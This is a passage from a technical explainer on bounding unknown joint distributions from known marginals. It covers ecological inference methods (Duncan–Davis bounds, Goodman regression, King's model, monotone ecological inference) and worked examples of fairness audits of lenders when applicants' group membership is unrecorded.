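Without data on occupation, the number of people in group B with low savings could be anywhere from 0 to 300. Splitting by occupation raises the minimum to 150. The counts of 400 and 250 among the 500 manual workers add up to 650, so at least 150 workers must be in both.

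There are two free numbers, one for each occupation, and they don't restrict each other. The number in the manual stratum can be at its maximum while the number in the office stratum is at its minimum. So the auditor can add the bounds across strata, and the sum is sharp. That wasn't possible for the third lender's groups, because they shared the same 400 approvals.

Ramineni and colleagues reach the same count for three binary variables by comparing eight unknown probabilities with six independent equations. However, the lower limits in their appendix are looser than the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds within each stratum because they omit the condition that the fourth cell can't be negative.

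Longer chains of tables can be combined in the same way. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) presents a theorem that Vorob'ev stated in 1959 and proved in 1962: tables that agree wherever they overlap always have a joint distribution if the pattern of overlaps is acyclic, meaning roughly that it contains no loops. The proof in *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (2016) adds the tables one at a time, ordered so that the variables each new table shares with the earlier ones all appear together in a single earlier table. Each step then repeats the formula above.

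### Three pairwise tables that no joint distribution fits

When the known marginals overlap in a loop, agreement on the overlaps does not guarantee that a joint distribution exists. Jha and Nechita (2024), in *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory*, give the example of three fair coins, each pair of which always disagrees. Each pairwise table is a valid distribution, with probability ½ for heads–tails and ½ for tails–heads. The tables agree on their overlaps, since each coin is heads half the time in both tables that include it. But no joint distribution has these three tables as its marginals, because at least two of any three coins must match.

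*Compatibility of subsystem states* gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for three binary variables. An equivalent test uses how often each pair disagrees. In any single outcome, either all three variables are equal and no pair disagrees, or one differs from the other two and exactly two pairs disagree. It follows that

- the three probabilities of disagreement add up to at most 2, and
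- none of them is larger than the sum of the other two.

If the pairwise tables are valid and agree on the single variables, these four inequalities also guarantee that a joint distribution exists. The coins violate one of the inequalities because their probabilities of disagreement add up to 3.

Boole studied this question in the nineteenth century, and according to *Bell's inequality* (2007), he derived the condition now named after the physicist John Bell. Quantum experiments violate this condition, but tables about people should satisfy it, since each applicant has one recorded sex, ethnicity and decision. If three published tables violate it, either they don't all describe the same people or at least one contains an error.

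Pairwise tables are often incompatible, even when none of them is extreme. Jha and Nechita study how often randomly drawn tables are compatible. For three fair coins, if each pair's probability of disagreement is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each of the four inequalities rules out a sixth of the possibilities, with no overlap, so only a third of the triples are compatible. With many variables, deciding whether a set of pairwise tables has a joint distribution is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

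Even when a joint distribution consistent with the pairwise tables exists, the tables don't determine it. *Graphs of Transportation Polytopes* (2007) gives general counts for three variables with l, m and n categories when either the single marginals or all the pairwise tables are fixed. The middle row below comes from applying the stratum argument with the m-category variable as the shared one.

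| What is known | Free numbers | Three binary variables |
|---|---|---|
| Three single marginals | lmn − l − m − n + 2 | 4 |
| Two tables sharing a variable | m(l − 1)(n − 1) | 2 |
| All three pairwise tables | (l − 1)(m − 1)(n − 1) | 1 |

### Quantities that don't depend on the coupling

Some quantities are the same for every coupling, so an auditor can compute them from marginals alone. To see which, choose two rows and two columns of a table. Add one person to each of the two cells on one diagonal and remove one person from each of the other two. No total changes. A linear quantity with weight w(i, j) on the cell in row i and column j changes by

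w(i, j) + w(k, l) − w(i, l) − w(k, j)

We can turn any coupling into any other by combining such swaps, including swaps of fractions of a person. The quantity is therefore the same for every coupling if this expression is always zero, which happens when each weight is the sum of a term for its row and a term for its column. For example, the average of score plus income is the same for every coupling because it equals the average score plus the average income. The average of score times income can vary between couplings, as can the share of people with a high score and a low income.

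The first lender's demographic disparity fails the test as well, since it rises with every approval moved from group B to group A.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, use a disparity that does pass, because their auditor starts with different information. This auditor knows each person's group and can query the model. Each query contains one person from each group, and the model's owner returns only the differences between the decisions. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, the answer is +1 if the model approves only the person from A, −1 if it approves only the person from B, and 0 if it treats them alike. Ajarra and Basu call such functions bias probes.

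The auditor has to decide how to pair people from the two groups, and each way of pairing them is a coupling of the groups. Ajarra and Basu prove that the expected answer equals the demographic disparity under every coupling, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages, and each average depends on only one group. The example below shows this for a model that approves 60% of group A and 35% of group B, with the pairing described by how the two decisions are related.

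| Pairing | Only A approved | Only B approved | Same decision | Average answer | Queries for a margin of ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comonotone | 25% | 0% | 75% | +0.25 | about 290 |
| Independent | 39% | 14% | 47% | +0.25 | about 720 |
| Countermonotone | 60% | 35% | 5% | +0.25 | about 1,360 |

The last column assumes that the auditor draws pairs at random, averages the answers and wants 95% confidence. The answers vary least under the comonotone pairing, so the auditor needs the fewest queries there. An auditor can't arrange that pairing exactly without knowing the decisions in advance, but matching people with similar incomes may approximate it.

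Ajarra and Basu's algorithm skips pairs whose answers it can already infer, so these query counts, which assume simple averaging, don't apply to it. They note that the coupling determines what the queries reveal, and they require the auditor to choose it before the audit begins.

Their result does not help a lender without group records. A bias probe pairs two different people whose groups are known, and the auditor chooses the pairing. The lender's missing coupling links the decision on each applicant to that applicant's group. This coupling is a fact about the applicants, and the disparity depends on it.

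## How has ecological inference dealt with the same gap?

In ecological inference about voting, each stratum is usually a precinct, the area served by one polling place. Election results and a census give the totals of its two-by-two table, but not the cells. Social scientists often have hundreds of these tables, and since 1950 they have argued about how much they can learn about the cells from the differences between precincts.

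Suppose a town has three precincts with 10,000 eligible voters each:

| Precinct | Group A | Group B | Voted | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 60% |
| 3 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| All | 15,000 | 15,000 | 18,000 | 60% |

Turnout can be highest where group A is largest even if members of group A don't vote at a higher rate than members of group B.

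In 1950 W. S. Robinson showed that this kind of reasoning can fail, because a correlation between area averages need not match the correlation between the people who live there. Inferring one from the other is called the ecological fallacy. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, illustrate it with the 1968 US presidential election, in which George Wallace ran as a segregationist. In North Carolina, Wallace did best in counties with large Black populations. Yet in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted reported choosing him. His support came from White voters, and it was stronger where more of their neighbours were Black. In neighbouring South Carolina, the county pattern was reversed.

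### What the precinct totals establish

In 1953, Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis worked out what area totals imply without any assumptions, by computing the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds in each area and adding them up. Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*, reproduce Duncan and Davis's example of 409,853 employed women in Chicago in 1940, of whom 27,601 were nonwhite and 33,674 worked in domestic service. If every nonwhite woman was a domestic servant, the other 6,073 servants were white. If no nonwhite woman was, all 33,674 were white. So between 1.6% and 8.8% of the white women did this work, and between 0% and 100% of the nonwhite women did.

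The same calculation for the town gives these limits on the number of group A members who voted:

| Precinct | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 + 6,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 + 9,000 − 10,000 = 8,000 | 9,000 |
| All | 9,000 | 15,000 |

At the minimum, 9,000 members of each group voted, and turnout was 60% in both. At the maximum, all 15,000 members of group A voted and only 3,000 members of group B did, which gives rates of 100% and 20%. The gap in turnout (A minus B) is therefore between 0 and 80 points. The town's overall totals alone would allow a gap anywhere from −80 to +80 points. The precinct data rule out higher turnout in group B, but not equal turnout.

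The table with no gap looks odd because group B votes at a higher rate than group A in every precinct: 33% against 0% in precinct 1, 100% against 20% in precinct 2, and 100% against 89% in precinct 3. Group A matches group B's overall rate only because most of its members live where turnout is high.

Researchers disagree about how useful such bounds are. McCartan and Kuriwaki argue in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2026) that they are often too wide in practice and that the ranges for different groups almost always overlap. Cho and Manski consider even wide bounds worth computing, because researchers who disagree about every assumption can still agree on the bounds.

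### Two assumptions and two answers

Also in 1953, Leo Goodman showed how an assumption could produce a single answer. Suppose that each group votes at the same rate in every precinct, a for group A and b for group B. This is the constancy assumption. If x is group A's share of a precinct, then

turnout = ax + b(1 − x) = b + (a − b)x

This is a straight line, and its slope is the gap between the groups. A researcher can fit the line to the precincts by regression and extend it to hypothetical precincts where x is 0 or 1. In the town, turnout rises by 0.6 as x rises by 0.8, so the slope is 0.75. Extending the line down from precinct 1 gives b = 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.225. Extending it up from precinct 3 gives a = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.975.

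Goodman did not recommend this as a general method, and Cho and Manski quote the warning that it works only "in very special circumstances". Constancy requires people in a homogeneous neighbourhood to vote like members of the same group in a mixed one, which was not true of White voters in North Carolina in 1968. Even so, ecological inference is now a standard way to measure racially polarised voting in US Voting Rights Act cases, and Kuriwaki and McCartan note that its users sometimes don't consider whether they are committing the ecological fallacy.

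In 1991 the statistician David Freedman and colleagues proposed the neighbourhood model, which assumes the opposite. Rates can differ between precincts, but within a precinct both groups vote at the same rate. Group A's turnout is then an average of the precincts' turnout, weighted by where its members live:

A: (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) / 1.5 = 1.14 / 1.5 = 0.76

B: (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 1.5 = 0.66 / 1.5 = 0.44

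The gap falls from 75 points to 32. According to Cho and Manski, Freedman and colleagues intended the model as a demonstration that the result depends largely on the choice of assumption, not as a serious way to study voters.

| Precinct | A voted (Goodman) | B voted (Goodman) | A voted (neighbourhood) | B voted (neighbourhood) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 975 | 2,025 | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 |
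| 2 | 4,875 | 1,125 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 8,775 | 225 | 8,100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| All | 14,625 | 3,375 | 11,400 | 6,600 | 18,000 |

Both models match every total exactly, so the totals can't show which is right. Goodman's model fits the perfectly straight line through the three precincts, but so does the neighbourhood model, which implies here that both groups in each precinct vote at the rate 0.225 + 0.75x. More precincts wouldn't help, since each adds one equation and two unknown rates.

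The totals can sometimes rule out constancy. If turnout in the three precincts had been 25%, 60% and 95%, Goodman's line would have put group A's turnout at 104%. The totals can never rule out the neighbourhood model, because equal rates within a precinct are always possible, but that is not evidence for it. The model's answer also depends on how officials draw the precinct boundaries. Merging precincts 1 and 2 would change its estimate of the gap from 32 points to 24 without changing anyone's vote.

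Wendy Tam Cho and George Judge suggested picking the table that could arise in the greatest number of ways, which requires no theory of voting. There are many more ways to select 3,000 voters from each group of 5,000 than to select 4,875 from one and 1,125 from the other. For two groups, the rule always gives nearly equal rates within each precinct, so it reproduces the neighbourhood model's answer. McCartan and Kuriwaki object that such rules have no statistical or substantive justification and that nobody can quantify their bias.

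### King's model and its critics

Gary King's 1997 book, *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, combined Goodman's regression with Duncan and Davis's bounds. In each precinct, the two unknown rates must satisfy ax + b(1 − x) = turnout, so the possible pairs (a, b) form a line segment. For precinct 2, the segment runs from (1.0, 0.2) through (0.6, 0.6) to (0.2, 1.0).

King assumed that the true pairs for all precincts come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that no rate falls below 0 or above 1. The researcher estimates its centre and spread from all the segments. The estimate for each precinct then comes from the part of the distribution along that precinct's segment. Unlike Goodman's regression, this method gives an estimate for every precinct and never produces an impossible rate such as 104%.

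King conceded that constancy is usually false. He defended the model by arguing that officials draw most areas for administrative convenience, so areas in the same dataset tend to have a lot in common and their rates usually cluster around a single peak.

Critics, including Freedman and colleagues in a 1998 review, replied that the estimates and their margins of error are unreliable when the assumptions fail. Cho and Manski add that King offered no empirical evidence for the assumed distribution, and that in most simulations the model gave practically the same estimates as ordinary regression.

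Kuriwaki and McCartan explain why. King's model draws each precinct's pair of rates without regard to the precinct's group share, so on average the rates are unrelated to that share. Goodman's regression needs the same condition, which is a little weaker than constancy because rates can vary as long as they don't vary systematically with the group share. King's additions often make estimates more precise when the condition holds, but they don't reduce the bias when it fails. In the town, all three segments pass through the point (0.975, 0.225), so the best-fitting distribution would be concentrated tightly around that point, and King's model would return roughly Goodman's answer.

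### Reporting a set instead of a point

Cho and Manski argue that most of this work began with assumptions when it should have begun by finding the identified set without any. They recommend then adding assumptions one at a time, starting with the most plausible, and reporting how much each one shrinks the set, so that readers can stop at the last assumption they believe. Constancy usually shrinks the set to a single point. If it leaves no values, constancy is false.

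Duncan and Davis's bounds covered only two groups and two outcomes. In 2002, Philip Cross and Charles Manski extended them to any number of groups and outcomes. As with the larger tables in the previous section, the possible combinations of group averages form a convex set with finitely many corners, and a researcher can compute those corners.

They applied the result to the 1996 US presidential election to ask whether the Democratic candidate would still have won if the population had had the age and ethnic make-up forecast for a later year. They assumed that each combination of age and ethnic group in each state would have voted as it did in 1996, but those votes are unknown. With the population forecast for 2004, the candidate would have received between 302 and 477 electoral votes, more than the 270 needed to win even at the low end. With the population forecast for 2020, the range was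 51 to 538, so the candidate could have won or lost.

### Monotone ecological inference

Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2026), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, take a position between the assumption-free bounds and the single estimates. They start by working out exactly what makes each of the two simple models wrong. Two associations matter:

- The between-group association is the average covariance between voting and membership of group A among people in the same precinct. It is positive if members of group A tend to vote more than their neighbours in group B.
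- The within-group association is the average covariance between voting and the precinct's share of group A among people in the same group. It is positive if people tend to vote more when they live among more members of group A, whichever group they belong to.

Write V for the variance of group membership among individuals, which is q(1 − q) when group A's overall share is q, and S for the variance of group A's share across precincts. The errors are then

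Goodman's gap − true gap = within-group association / S

neighbourhood gap − true gap = −(between-group association) / V

Goodman's regression is therefore right only if the within-group association is zero, and the neighbourhood model is right only if the between-group association is zero. Elzayn and colleagues also prove that the neighbourhood gap always equals S/V times Goodman's gap. In the town, S = (0.16 + 0 + 0.16) / 3 ≈ 0.107 and V = 0.25, so S/V ≈ 0.427. Multiplying this by Goodman's gap of 75 points gives the 32 points found earlier. Both models can be right only if there is no gap or if every precinct contains a single group.

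Researchers can rarely justify the claim that an association is exactly zero, but they may have good reason to believe that it is positive or negative. If the within-group association is positive, Goodman's estimate is too high and becomes an upper limit. If the between-group association is positive, the neighbourhood estimate is too low and becomes a lower limit. Combining these limits with Duncan and Davis's bounds gives the following sharp bounds for the town:

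| Assumption | Gap in turnout (A − B) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 80 points |
| Between-group association zero or positive | 32 to 80 |
| Between-group association zero or negative | 0 to 32 |
| Within-group association zero or positive | 0 to 75 |
| Within-group association zero or negative | 75 to 80 |
| Both associations have the same sign | 32 to 75 |

The last row assumes that the two associations have the same sign, but the researcher doesn't need to know which sign. If both were negative, the gap would be at most 32 points and at least 75, which is impossible, so both must be positive. Elzayn and colleagues call the assumption of a shared sign contextual reinforcement. It is plausible when a group's behaviour influences its neighbours or local policy, so that the surroundings amplify existing differences. It would be wrong in a town where members of group A vote less than their neighbours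 but live in precincts with better polling places. The true gap could then be anywhere from 0 to 32 points, which overlaps the range in the last row only at 32.

Elzayn and colleagues used the method to study the gap in COVID-19 vaccination rates between US voters who chose the Republican candidate in 2020 and all other voters. For each of 3,115 counties, they had the share of residents with at least one dose by the end of 2021 and the Republican share of the vote. The gap is the vaccination rate among Republican voters minus the rate among other voters.

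| Method or assumption | Vaccination gap |
|---|---|
| Bounds without assumptions | −77.4 to +52.8 points |
| Neighbourhood model | −5.5 |
| Goodman's regression | −47.9 |
| Between-group association zero or negative | −77.4 to −5.5 |
| Within-group association zero or negative | −47.9 to +52.8 |
| Both associations have the same sign | −47.9 to −5.5 |

The same-sign assumption narrows the range by 67% and implies that Republican voters had the lower rate. Allowing for sampling error widens the range only slightly, to between −51.8 and −5.1 points. *Monotone Ecological Inference*, a preprint by Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), also reports bounds of 33% to 56% on the Republican rate and 61% to 81% on the Democratic rate.

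The case for the assumption is partly theoretical. Vaccine scepticism in a mostly Republican county could discourage residents of either party from getting vaccinated through social pressure, and could lead voters to elect officials who oppose vaccine mandates. Elzayn and colleagues also checked the assumption by matching voter registrations to electronic health records for about 1.3 million registered Republicans and Democrats in 2,576 counties. In this linked sample, registered Republicans had lower vaccination rates than registered Democrats in similar counties, and members of both parties had lower rates where the Republican vote share was higher, so both associations were negative.

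Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that this check is limited, because people in the health records may not be typical of all voters and party registration is not the same as a vote. Their results held when they changed the matching rules and reweighted the sample. An unrepresentative sample is also less of a problem here than for estimating the gap directly, since only the signs of two quantities have to be correct. Auditors can use the same kind of sign assumption when they have to infer group membership from proxies.

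### Weaker conditions for a single estimate

Researchers who need a single number can try to make Goodman's condition more believable. McCartan and Kuriwaki require it to hold only among precincts with similar observed characteristics, such as income and population density. Among such precincts, the groups' average rates must be unrelated to the precinct's group share and size. White voters in Seattle can then differ from White voters in rural Georgia, as long as the observed characteristics account for the relevant differences.

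If Z stands for the covariates, this condition implies that

expected turnout = f(Z) × x + g(Z) × (1 − x)

where f and g are the groups' expected rates in precincts with covariates Z. Turnout is still linear in the group share x, but f and g can have almost any shape. To estimate group A's overall turnout, a researcher

1. fits this equation by a regression that can use many covariates while limiting how closely it follows the noise in the data,
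2. predicts turnout for each precinct as if everyone there belonged to group A, and averages the predictions, giving more weight to precincts where more members of the group live, and
3. adds a correction, a weighted average of the regression's errors, to remove the bias that the first step introduces.

McCartan and Kuriwaki call this a debiased estimator. It is "doubly robust", meaning it still works if either the regression or the weights in the correction are wrong, but not if both are.

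No correction can help if the covariates leave too little variation in the group share. If income in the town were perfectly correlated with group A's share, researchers could not separate the effect of income from the difference between the groups. So covariates that make the condition believable can also make the estimate unstable.

McCartan and Kuriwaki compared several methods on 1,000 simulated datasets with 500 areas each. They generated the data in a way that suits King's model, but let covariates influence both the group shares and the outcomes.

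| Method | Covariates used? | Typical error | 95% intervals that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman | No | 5.4 points | 31% |
| King | No | 5.1 points | 22% |
| Goodman | Yes | 1.4 points | 86% |
| King | Yes | 1.6 points | 74% |
| Debiased estimator | Yes | 1.3 points | 99% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the covariates, since Goodman's regression did almost as well as the new estimator once it used them too. The new estimator's main advantage was its margins of error, because those of the other methods were too narrow, even for King's method on data that suited it.

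### Tests against known answers

Simulated data satisfy the key condition by design, but real voters may not. Some US states record each voter's race and party registration, so researchers can add up the records by precinct, apply a method to the totals and check its estimates against the individual records.

McCartan and Kuriwaki did this for Republican registration in 1,759 precincts around Miami. Hispanic voters' registration there is hard to estimate, because 40% of those in mostly Cuban neighbourhoods are registered Republicans, compared with 24% elsewhere. Goodman's regression without covariates overestimated the rate by 9 points for both White and Hispanic voters, and gave impossible negative rates for Black and Asian voters. With a full set of covariates, the debiased estimator was off by 2 points for White voters, 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for Black voters. Its 95% intervals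 contained the true rate for all four groups, though only barely for White voters. The covariates included past election results and the Cuban share of the Hispanic population. A researcher without such closely related information should expect larger errors.

A test by Kuriwaki and McCartan on 2,465 precincts in North Carolina went less well. There, 19.5% of White voters and 73.8% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points, but King's model estimated a gap of 72 points. With covariates for education, age, income, density and distance to a city, the debiased estimator reduced the error by 6 points but still overstated the gap. Every method they tried overestimated Democratic registration among Black voters by about 10 to 20 points.

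They also examined ticket splitting, voting for one party's presidential candidate and the other party's candidate for Congress. Anonymous ballot records from 63 congressional districts in 2020 show that 5.2% of people who voted for a major-party presidential candidate split their tickets. The methods tended to underestimate ticket splitting, often by 2 or 3 percentage points. In part of one Wisconsin district, 16% of Joe Biden's voters backed the Republican House candidate. Goodman's regression estimated 9%, and implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters had backed the Republican.

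The errors have a common cause. Black voters in heavily Black precincts are more likely to be Democrats than Black voters in mixed ones, and Biden's voters are least likely to split their tickets in precincts that Biden won almost unanimously. These concentrated precincts have the most influence on the regression line, so it exaggerates the difference between groups. Elzayn and colleagues' formula predicts this error when the within-group association has the same sign as the gap. Their same-sign bounds allow for it by using Goodman's estimate only as an upper limit on the size of the gap.

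Outside such tests, nobody can confirm that the covariates are sufficient. McCartan and Kuriwaki therefore calculate how much an unobserved characteristic could bias an estimate, given how strongly it is related to the outcome and to the group shares. They judge what strength is realistic from the covariates they have. In North Carolina, leaving out any one of those covariates would change the estimated racial gap in registration by less than 10 points, so they remain confident that a large gap exists. They estimate ticket splitting at only about one percentage point and conclude that a further covariate could reasonably change that estimate.

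## What can an audit say when group membership is missing?

An auditor without group records has much the same problem as a researcher with precinct totals. The auditor's strata are the values of a proxy, such as neighbourhood or surname, and the unknown cells count approvals by group instead of votes by group. But auditors also ask about true positive rates, which involve a third variable, the actual outcome, and they often have to compare several groups at once.

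Kallus and colleagues worked out what the data can establish in each of these cases. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) criticises audits that rely on predicted race and lists bounds like theirs as one possible alternative.

### Two datasets with nothing to link them

Their framework covers the first lender's situation, with decisions and proxies in one file, groups and proxies in another, and no way to match people across the two. They call the first file the primary dataset and the second the auxiliary dataset. The primary dataset may also contain true outcomes. With enough records, an auditor can learn how common each combination of decision and outcome is within each stratum, and what share of the people in it belong to each group.

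The framework assumes that both datasets are random samples from the same population, which is doubtful for a lender that uses a census. But Kallus and colleagues point out that their bounds only require the group shares to match within each stratum. The strata can differ in size between the two datasets, so most applicants can come from a few rich neighbourhoods, as long as the auditor weights the neighbourhoods by their number of applicants. The bounds may miss the true disparity, however, if members of group A apply more often than their neighbours. For example, if half the residents of a neighbourhood belong to group A but 70% of its applicants do, the census gives the wrong total for that neighbourhood's table.

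The two datasets can also be inconsistent on the variables they share. Ramineni and colleagues, who list the feasible joint distributions, report that useful estimates are still possible in that case.

### Why the disparity is unidentified

Suppose a lender approved 800 of the 1,000 applicants in a neighbourhood, where 900 applicants belong to group A and 100 to group B. If one approved applicant from B and one refused applicant from A had each belonged to the other's group, the lender's file would be the same, because it doesn't record groups. The census would also be the same, with 900 applicants from A and 100 from B. But group A would have one more approval and group B one fewer, so the disparity would be different.

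Kallus and colleagues turn this idea into a proof. They start with the joint distribution in which decision and group are independent within every stratum. If a stratum's approval rate and group share both lie strictly between 0 and 1, none of its four cells is empty. They can therefore add a small amount of probability to the cell for approved members of A and adjust the other three cells to keep the totals the same. Both joint distributions fit the data but give different disparities. The argument needs only one stratum with mixed groups and mixed decisions, as long as it contains a positive share of the applicants.

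So demographic disparity is identified only if, within each stratum defined by the proxies, everyone belongs to the same group or everyone receives the same decision. Few real proxies come close. Surnames and addresses predict ethnicity imperfectly, and a lender that uses information such as credit history will make different decisions about people with the same surname and address.

The proof for true positive rate disparity needs a more careful exchange, because moving approvals between groups could also change how many members of each group would repay, and so change both the numerator and the denominator of the rate. The exchange therefore has to involve two people who would both repay, an approved member of B and a refused member of A. This keeps the number of potential repayers in each group the same, but raises A's true positive rate and lowers B's.

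### Bounds on demographic disparity

An auditor can find the range by applying the two-event bounds within each stratum and adding up the results, as Duncan and Davis did for areas. Suppose a fourth lender received 1,000 applications from each of two neighbourhoods. Group A's share is 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and the approval rates are 0.8 and 0.3.

| Neighbourhood | Group A | Group B | Approved | Fewest approved in A | Most approved in A |
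|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 800 | 700 | 800 |
| 2 | 200 | 800 | 300 | 0 | 200 |
| Sum of the two | 1,100 | 900 | 1,100 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Using overall totals only | 1,100 | 900 | 1,100 | 200 | 1,100 |

If group A has 700 approvals, its approval rate is 700 / 1,100 = 64%. The other 400 approvals go to group B, whose rate is 400 / 900 = 44%, so the disparity is +19 points. If group A has 1,000 approvals, the rates are 91% and 11%, and the disparity is +80 points. The overall totals alone would allow any disparity from −82 to +100 points.

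In general, let s(z) be the share of applicants in stratum z, p(z) the approval rate there and q(z) group A's share there. The share t of all applicants who are both approved and in group A then satisfies

Σ s(z) × max(0, p(z) + q(z) − 1) ≤ t ≤ Σ s(z) × min(p(z), q(z))

and each limit on t gives a limit on the disparity through the earlier formula, (t − pq) / (q(1 − q)). Here the lower limit on t is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35 and the upper limit is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. Since pq is 0.3025 and q(1 − q) is 0.2475, the disparity lies between 0.19 and 0.80.

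The limits stay sharp when added across strata, as they did for the two occupations earlier. The limits for the two groups can also be reached at the same time. The disparity is smallest when A has the fewest approvals and B has the most, and with two groups the same table gives both.

Kallus and colleagues instead write the formula in terms of the share of approved applicants in a stratum who belong to group A. That share must be between 87.5% and 100% for the 800 people approved in the first neighbourhood, and between 0% and 67% for the 300 approved in the second. Multiplying these shares by the number approved gives the limits in the table. This version separates who got a loan, which the lender knows, from how likely an approved person is to belong to each group, which it doesn't know.

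### When do proxies narrow the range?

The range for t in a single table is as wide as the smallest of its four totals. With strata, the width is the average of those smallest totals:

width of the range for t = Σ s(z) × min(p(z), 1 − p(z), q(z), 1 − q(z))

For the two neighbourhoods, this is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, compared with 0.45 for the overall totals. A stratum adds little to the width if nearly everyone in it belongs to one group, or if the lender made the same decision about nearly everyone in it. A proxy can therefore help by predicting either the group or the decision.

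Most of the remaining width comes from the second neighbourhood, where group A may have received between 0 and 200 of the approvals. Suppose surnames split the applicants there into two strata. The first has 200 people, 170 of them in group A, and 60 approvals. The second has 800 people, 30 of them in group A, and 240 approvals. Group A then received between 30 and 60 approvals in the first stratum and between 0 and 30 in the second, so its range for the neighbourhood shrinks from 0–200 to 30–90. The range for the disparity shrinks from 19–80 points to 25–58 points.

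Splitting applicants into strata never widens the range of possible approval rates for a group, but it may not narrow it either. For example, if group B makes up 10% and 30% of applicants in two neighbourhoods of equal size, and the lender approves 50% and 60% of applicants there, each neighbourhood has enough approvals to cover every member of B, and enough refusals too. Group B's approval rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, just as it could without the neighbourhood data. For a minority smaller than both the approved and the refused applicants overall, strata help only if its members outnumber one of those two categories in at least one stratum. A proxy that shows only that the minority is somewhat more common in some places than in others may not help at all.

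### Why strata can rule out parity

Two marginals alone can never exclude a disparity of zero, yet the fourth lender's range starts at +19 points. To see why, suppose it approved both groups at the same rate within each neighbourhood. Group A would receive 720 approvals in the first and 60 in the second, an overall rate of 780 / 1,100 = 71%. Group B would receive 80 and 240, an overall rate of 320 / 900 = 36%. The disparity would still be 35 points, because most members of group A live where the lender approves most applicants.

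The lender couldn't have favoured group B within the neighbourhoods by enough to cancel those 35 points and give the groups equal rates overall. In the first neighbourhood, it could have moved at most 20 approvals from group A to group B, because only 20 more members of B were left to approve. In the second, it could have moved at most 60, because group A had only 60 approvals. Moving all 80 lowers the disparity by 16 points, to 19.

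The same reasoning splits the disparity into two parts:

disparity = (C + W) / (q(1 − q))

Here C is the covariance between the strata's approval rates and their group A shares. The auditor can calculate C from the known totals, and it is 0.0875 for the two neighbourhoods. W is the average over strata of the gap between the true cell and the cell that independence would give. The auditor doesn't know W, but the limits on the cells keep it between −0.04 and +0.11. The auditor can rule out parity when C is too large for W to cancel. If the auditor has only the overall totals, there is a single stratum and C is zero, so parity is always possible.

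C alone gives the neighbourhood model's estimate of 35 points, which is correct if decision and group are unrelated within each stratum (conditional independence). The lower bound of 19 points holds without this assumption.

An auditor who has ruled out parity still doesn't know whether anyone's group affected a decision. The bounds show that the fourth lender's decisions favour group A overall, but the lender may have treated neighbours from different groups alike, since equal rates within each neighbourhood always fit the data. It may also have favoured A in both neighbourhoods, or B in both.

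### Bounds on true positive rate disparity

Now suppose the auditor also knows who would repay:

| | Neighbourhood 1 | Neighbourhood 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 700 | 250 |
| Approved, would default | 100 | 50 |
| Refused, would repay | 150 | 100 |
| Refused, would default | 50 | 600 |

Each neighbourhood has four combinations of decision and outcome and two groups, which leaves three free numbers instead of one. Let x be the number of people in group A whom the lender approved and who would repay, and y the number in group A whom it refused and who would repay. Group A's true positive rate is

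x / (x + y)

For demographic disparity, the denominator is the size of the group, which the auditor knows. Here it is the number of potential repayers in the group, and the auditor knows neither that number nor how many of them the lender approved. So the disparity is not a linear function of the unknown cells. The auditor also cannot bound the rate in each neighbourhood and average the results, because the correct weights are the unknown numbers of repayers.

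Group A's true positive rate rises with x and falls with y, so its maximum combines the largest possible x with the smallest possible y. The two-event bounds give both. In the first neighbourhood, all 700 approved repayers could belong to group A. At least 50 of the 150 refused repayers must also belong to A, because group B has only 100 members there. In the second neighbourhood, group A could have up to 200 approved repayers and no refused ones. So x is at most 900, y is at least 50, and A's true positive rate is at most 900 / 950, or about 95%. The minimum combines the smallest x with the largest y.

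| | x in A | y in A | Rate in A | Approved repayers in B | Refused repayers in B | Rate in B | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 600 | 250 | 71% | 350 | 0 | 100% | −29 points |
| Upper end | 900 | 50 | 95% | 50 | 200 | 20% | +75 points |

The number of repayers in group A is 850 at one end of the range and 950 at the other. An auditor who fixed this denominator at a best guess would get the wrong range.

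The largest x and the smallest y can occur together, even though both count members of the same group. Kallus and colleagues prove this by checking each possible case. It works because people who would default don't affect the true positive rate, so the auditor can assign them to whichever group still needs members to reach its known size. The assignment that gives group A its highest rate also gives group B its lowest, so the bounds on the disparity are sharp as well.

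The fourth lender's data establish that group A had the higher approval rate, but not which group had the higher true positive rate (the approval rate among people who would repay), or whether those rates were equal. An auditor who inferred one kind of disparity from the other would be going beyond the data.

The same method gives bounds on the true negative rate, the share of people with a negative outcome whom the lender refuses. Exchanging the roles of decision and outcome gives bounds on the gap in repayment rates among approved applicants. The 2021 journal version by Kallus and colleagues has a misprint in these formulas, with a maximum where the upper limit needs a minimum. Their 2020 version has the correct formula.

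### Comparing three or more groups

With three groups, an auditor needs to find only two disparities, A minus B and A minus C, because B minus C follows by subtraction. As with the third lender, reporting a separate range for each disparity would lose information, because all the groups share the same approvals.

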